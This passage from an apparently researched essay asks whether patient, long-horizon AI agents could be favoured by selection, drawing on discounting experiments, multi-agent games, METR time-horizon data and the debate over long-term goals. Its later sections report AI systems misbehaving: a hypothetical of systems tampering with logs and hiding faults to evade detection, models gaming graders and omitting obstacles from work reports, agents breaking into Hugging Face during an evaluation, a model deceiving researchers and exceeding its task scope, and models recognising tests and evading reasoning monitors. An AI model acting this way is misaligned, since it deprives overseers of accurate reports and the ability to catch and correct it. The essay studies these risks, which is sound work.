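If k were 0.5, a value chosen for illustration and not measured in GPT-4o, a reward a year away would have two-thirds of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward a century away would have about 2%. An agent that discounted by a third every year would give the reward a century away almost no weight. Under the logarithmic saving model, a hyperbolic agent that kept replanning, each time for the next hundred years, would spend about 13% of its wealth a year, compared with 41% for the agent with the constant rate.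 An agent with a 3% discount rate would still overtake the hyperbolic agent, growing from 1% of their joint wealth to half in about 47 years.

Hyperbolic discounting also makes an agent change its mind as a reward gets closer. With the same k, it would take 1,000 dollars today over 1,300 dollars in a year. If offered 1,000 dollars in ten years or 1,300 dollars in eleven, it would plan to wait for the larger sum, but once the ten years had passed, it would take the 1,000 dollars. An AI system with such preferences would behave much more patiently if it could bind itself to its earlier plan.

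### Whether stated choices reveal goals

Mazeika and colleagues say they rely mainly on stated preferences, which come from asking, and less on revealed preferences, which come from observing behaviour. They argue that models making such consistent choices are not just haphazardly repeating opinions from the training data, and that they have value systems in a meaningful sense. Consistency is evidence that the answers aren't noise, but a model could be consistent because it imitates a consistent person. Human choices between sooner and later payments often fit hyperbolic curves too, and models learn from a great deal of human writing, so a good imitator would produce GPT-4o's result whatever its own goals were.

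Answers to the question about money are particularly hard to interpret because a model in a chat has no bank account and nothing to buy. It may be predicting what a sensible person would choose, or giving the answer it would recommend to a user. Even choices with real money at stake can be misleading, as the implausibly high discount rates in the Danish experiment showed.

Researchers could get better evidence by giving an agent a real budget for several months and letting it choose between spending on its current task and investing in later ones. The case for a patient goal would be much stronger if the agent kept postponing spending without being asked to, even after researchers reworded its instructions. An agent's stated choices could still matter if they were only imitation, because it might manage money in line with them.

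### Agents told how patient to be

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) assigned discount factors to the agents, which avoided the problem of measuring them. Nine copies of a language model played a donation game in which a donor could give up 1 point so that another agent received 5. No pair met twice, but a donor was the recipient in its next encounter. Recipients publicly reported how donors had behaved, so a generous agent could earn a reputation that other agents would reward.

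A donor loses 1 point now and can gain 5 at the next encounter. Donating is therefore worthwhile for a self-interested agent with a discount factor of at least 1/5, provided that others reward a good reputation. Zhu and colleagues tested one discount factor below this threshold and two above it, with five runs for each model. The table gives the percentage of opportunities in which donors gave.

| Model | Factor 0.1 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 0.99 |
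|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The first two models follow the theory closely. DeepSeek's reasoning mode defected at a discount factor of 0.1 and cooperated at 0.5, and in one explanation of its choice it compared the immediate gain from defecting with the discounted loss of reputation. GPT-4o Mini gave almost every time regardless of the discount factor, so its generosity doesn't measure patience. Several of the other averages combine runs with very different results.

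Patience had little effect when agents could not expect others to reward a good reputation. At a factor of 0.99, all four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models stopped donating altogether without the public reports of how others had behaved. Even with the reports, they mostly refused to donate when they knew that the game would end after a fixed number of rounds.

These agents were patient because of their instructions. Anyone who can edit the instructions can make the agents impatient without retraining them, so their patience is much easier to change than the selection argument assumes. Patience could also spread very easily. If a company found that agents with a factor of 0.99 earned more, it could copy one line of text to all its agents in a day, whatever models they used.

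Every agent in a given game had the same discount factor, so the results do not show whether patient agents would displace impatient ones. Two additional tests come closer to showing this. In one, Zhu and colleagues introduced an agent that always refused to give, and the others gave it less and less as reports of its behaviour accumulated. In the other, two agents always refused to give, praised each other and made false accusations against the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more points than the pair. If agents with more points had produced more copies, the pair's share of the population would have shrunk in those games.

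Neither test let agents reproduce, and the agents that refused to give followed a fixed rule unrelated to impatience. A direct test of the selection argument could use the same game with agents that have different discount factors. Agents would spend points either on something their instructions told them to value or on copies of themselves, and the copies would inherit the instructions. Researchers could measure how quickly the patient agents' share rose, and whether it still rose when some of the copies came from a different model.

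### Sharing a resource for 120 rounds

Researchers can also lengthen the game without changing the agents. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a game in which five copies of a language model harvest from a shared pool of at most 100 units, such as fish in a lake. Each agent privately decides how much to take, aiming to maximise its own harvest in the long run. Whatever remains then doubles, up to 100, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. The group can take 50 units per round, or 10 per agent, without shrinking the pool. Over 120 rounds, taking 50 units in every round but the last and then all 100 would yield 6,050 units, compared with 100 for emptying the pool in the first round.

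In the standard game of 12 rounds, the shared resource lasted for about a quarter of the game on average when agents reasoned only about the most useful next action. It lasted for 85% of the game when a prompt told the same model to work out first how the group should divide the resource. The aim and the rules were the same in both cases, so the early collapse was not a sign of short-sighted goals.

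Yuan and colleagues then ran the game for 120 rounds. In the fishing version, agents with the better prompt maintained the pool until the final rounds and then emptied it. They knew when the game would end, and leftover fish were worth nothing to them. In two harder versions, half of the runs had ended by round 12 in one and by round 28 in the other. The agents usually harvested almost exactly the sustainable amount, but then in a single round they divided the whole pool among themselves instead of half of it.

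If the risk of this mistake was the same in every round, it was about 6% per round in one version and 2.4% in the other. Even at 2.4%, only about one run in twenty would last 120 rounds. Agents that plan for a long future need to be extremely reliable when one error can destroy everything they have saved, and being more patient would not make their arithmetic more accurate.

The game also shows why patient agents may not save a shared resource. Suppose the pool is low and one agent leaves an extra unit in it. That unit becomes two by the next round, but if all five agents then harvest equally, the agent that held back gets only 0.4 of those two units. Even an agent that valued the next round as much as the present one would do better to take the unit now, unless its restraint persuaded the others to hold back too.

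## What the record of deployed AI systems shows

In the experiments, researchers decided how long each game lasted, what counted as success and which agents to copy. Outside the laboratory, developers and their customers make those choices, mostly for commercial reasons. Whether patient AI systems could become more common today therefore depends partly on whether anyone has a reason to build them.

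### Whether useful systems need long-term goals

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that developers could do very well without AI systems that have long-term goals. They defined a long-term goal as one that takes planning on the scale of maximising a company's value over a decade, or taking over the world. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing a program to a specification counted as short-term goals, because someone can judge the result on its own merits. They accepted that systems with long-term goals might exist, but argued that such systems could take control from people only if they were stronger than people helped by AI with short-term goals.

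Barak and Edelman doubted that AI systems with long-horizon goals would be favoured, partly because prediction gets harder further ahead. Complicated weather models beat simple rules a few days ahead, but their advantage fades as the forecast gets longer, and Barak and Edelman expected much the same in business and politics. If so, an AI engineer would be far more useful than an AI chief executive. Long tasks are also hard to train on. Suppose a system earns a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. About 37% of attempts at a 100-step task earn the reward. At 1,000 steps, only about one attempt in 23,000 does, which leaves almost no successes to train on.

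Barak and Edelman also thought that training on short tasks would not normally produce long-term goals. Their example is an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own later work. It could accept a low score for writing a faulty test, then collect high scores afterwards. They expected it not to, because training rewards each task separately. Krueger's game had almost the same structure, and ordinary training did teach the learners to ignore the later benefit, but they pursued it again when there was selection between learners. The argument is therefore weaker wherever developers choose between systems based on results that depend partly on the systems' earlier actions.

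Christiano, whom Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) identifies as a member of OpenAI's board, replied that developers might create long-term goals while trying to fix another problem. Suppose a company trains a system to write code and scores it by how well the business seems to run. The score rewards good code, but it also rewards hiding faults, altering logs and faking user reports. Months later, the company notices that customers have stopped coming back, discovers the tampering, and trains the system on those cases too. The system may learn not to tamper, or it may learn a longer-term goal of making the business look good and tamper only where the company won't find out in time. Each later correction could extend that goal further into the future.

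In Christiano's illustration, 95% of systems have short-term goals and tamper whenever they can, while 5% have long-term goals and wait. Removing the tamperers leaves only the patient systems. This is harsher than the earlier screening example because it includes no honest systems. If 20 of every 100 systems were honest, the patient ones would make up a fifth of those that remained. Christiano gave a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem under existing methods, and called that a wild guess.

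Much then depends on who the tampering harms. One objection to Christiano was that companies would have to ignore a known danger, even though a dishonest AI system harms its owner much as a dishonest employee does. A supporter of his view compared the problem to the overuse of antibiotics. Each company wants to get rid of its own visible problems, and the quickest fix may teach systems to hide them better, which harms everyone.

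Another participant pointed out that the limit on what counts as short-term can move. Suppose that AI systems can handle week-long tasks and every company agrees to train them on nothing longer. When month-long tasks become feasible, one company trains on them, its rivals follow, and month-long tasks become normal. Nearly every company could switch even if the advantage were no greater than that of having 50% more computing power. One of the pair answered that the cost of training might rise so steeply with task length that training would be profitable only on tasks far shorter than a plan to take over the world.

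In his report on scheming, Carlsmith expects strong but limited pressure to train AI systems for long-term aims. A company may want a system that maximises next year's profit without wanting one that cares about the galaxies trillions of years from now. Short-horizon systems can also serve long-term aims. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars legally by the end of next year, and you can't think of good next steps but can tell them from steps that merely look good. A system that cares only about your approval of its next suggestion could still guide you to that goal. Carlsmith still thinks people may well train systems with long-term goals, because such systems could turn out to be more competitive.

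Developers do have to deal with models that game the way they are scored. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds it very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. That is one commentator's judgement, but this kind of fault could tempt a developer to score its models over longer periods. An objective that doesn't reach beyond a single test can also cause serious harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

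### What longer task horizons measure

METR also produces the best-known measurements of task horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a system's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the system completes half the time. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, though METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not determine the upper limit of its abilities.

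METR updated its measurements in November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did much worse on the tasks in the update that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful.

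Figures from inside the companies are lower than benchmark estimates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He puts the corresponding benchmark estimates 33 and 41 times higher.

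Part of this gap arises because METR measures task length by how long skilled people take when they are new to the particular problem. Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. A task that takes a working week on METR's scale could therefore take one of OpenAI's own researchers about four hours, which is close to the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time. The gap at 80% reliability is too large for this difference in speed to explain.

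These results fit Barak and Edelman's view fairly well. Barak and Edelman counted writing a program as a short-term goal if someone could check the program, however long it took to write, and models have improved fastest on work that people can check automatically. But the tasks models can complete grew from a few minutes long in 2023 to a working week in 2026, so a limit based on what is currently feasible could also move a long way.

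These figures don't measure how far ahead a system's goals extend, because METR records only whether the system completes a task, and a system with goals for the year 3000 would try just as hard to pass as one whose only goal was to pass. If the current doubling time held, METR's time horizon would reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, in about 20 months. A system with long-term goals could then carry out a much longer plan, but the increase would not be evidence that any system had such goals.

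Developers also train models to take some account of the distant future. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that refuses to help build a bomb even if the bomb will not go off for a decade. A model does not need to save up wealth to refuse to contribute to distant harm, although wealth would be useful to a model that wanted to prevent all such harm.

### How long models last and what their successors keep

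Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index of AI capability. It counted 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. Models stay in service much longer than that because some customers keep using them after they lose the lead. Anthropic, for example, released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it 22 months later, in January 2026.

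Even 22 months is a short time to build wealth by saving. Suppose a model owned 1% of the wealth in some market, and its wealth grew 4 percentage points a year faster than its rivals'. After 22 months it would still own less than 1.1%. If it had a ten-year horizon and its rivals had a one-year horizon, the growth gap would be 90 points a year, and it would own about 5%. Selection over a single model's service life could therefore work against extreme impatience but would hardly distinguish between moderately patient systems. Under the biological rule of growth plus mortality, a model's retirement matters much less if a successor inherits its traits and resources.

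A developer can sometimes bring back a retired model. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so it could run Claude 3 Opus again with the same traits. While a model is in storage, it generates no revenue and no new copies.

New models resemble the ones they replace in some ways. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI found that both behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). But some behaviour changed within months, as the new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. The similarities don't show that a goal passed from one model to the next, because a company that keeps the same data, instructions and graders would probably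 get similar behaviour from a model trained from scratch. The reported results also didn't include a discount rate.

A model could influence its successor more directly by helping to build it. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff still attribute most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to people, although some specialists in the early stage of training developed ideas jointly with OpenAI's coding agent. The agents succeeded in 79% of their attempts to monitor training runs, but in only 29% of attempts to build the environments where models are trained and tested. Those environments determine which behaviour training rewards, so a patient system would have good reason to influence them if its goals included producing a patient successor.

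AI models contribute more to AI development each year. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, used mostly as an assistant to human researchers. Before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. If it is roughly right, AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors, but people still choose what those successors should be like.

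### Whose money the agents spend

AI agents inside companies use a lot of computing power that they do not own. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used agents worth $2,400 a day at the company's list prices, 62% more than in September. The top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. Agents are gaining resources quickly, but they gain them by being useful to someone else, and whatever they don't use goes back to the company.

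An agent that paid for its own computing would be more like the savers in Becker's model, but it could reinvest only what it earned above its running costs. iXBT reports that agents do about 5.7 eight-hour days of work per OpenAI researcher each day. Dividing the median spending of 2,400 dollars by that figure suggests that eight hours of agent work costs very roughly 400 dollars at list price, although the two figures may not describe the same researchers. A cheaper model would lower that cost.

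Early attempts to let agents manage money had mixed results. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock and set the prices, and it lost about a fifth of its roughly $1,000 in starting money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. A chatbot called Truth Terminal did better, mostly by luck. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, and enthusiasts later gave it digital tokens whose soaring price made its holdings worth more than a million dollars on paper. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the wallet, so the chatbot could ask for money but could not stop him from taking it.

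These cases show that an agent can run a budget and that people will give money to agents. They do not show how much money agents manage in total, which may be growing fast. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* (November 2026) that agentic commerce, in which AI agents buy and sell on people's behalf, was rising rapidly. But a shopping agent that spends its customer's money saves nothing for itself, so growth in agentic commerce need not mean that agents are saving more.

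The law generally treats AI systems as property. An AI system is not a legal person in the United States, so it cannot own property, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule out personhood for AI. It would be easier to arrange for an AI system to control property than to own it. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up an American limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept such a company. In a simpler arrangement, a human owner would promise not to interfere, as the founder of a trust does, but could usually change their mind.

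### Models that developers held back

Developers can also stop a model before it reaches customers. In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, relays a report that during internal testing the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about its work. The company had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help, so it gave up a product that customers would have paid for.

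OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, only about seven weeks after the cancellation. It had also paused the training of its most capable systems and, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. That makes it harder for a model to acquire anything outside the company during training. But the cancellation removed only one version of Astra, and OpenAI could build the next from much the same methods and data. If those methods tend to produce an unwanted trait, rejecting one model does little to keep that trait out of later ones.

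OpenAI also rejected GPT-6.1 Astra for its behaviour, and none of the reported faults requires a long goal horizon. A system that wanted only to finish its current task might exceed its permissions and then hide the fact. A capable system with distant goals would have had good reason to behave well until after its release. Decisions like this one therefore select against systems that are caught misbehaving, whatever their horizon. They would catch a patient system only if it made a mistake or found an opportunity worth taking before release.

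The next such decision may be harder to get right. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, although OpenAI's monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they saw both its reasoning and its actions. In Lo and Zhao's model, people's support favours helpful systems only while people can accurately judge which ones are helpful. An AI system that can tell a test from real use is harder to judge accurately, even if it has no long-term goal to hide.
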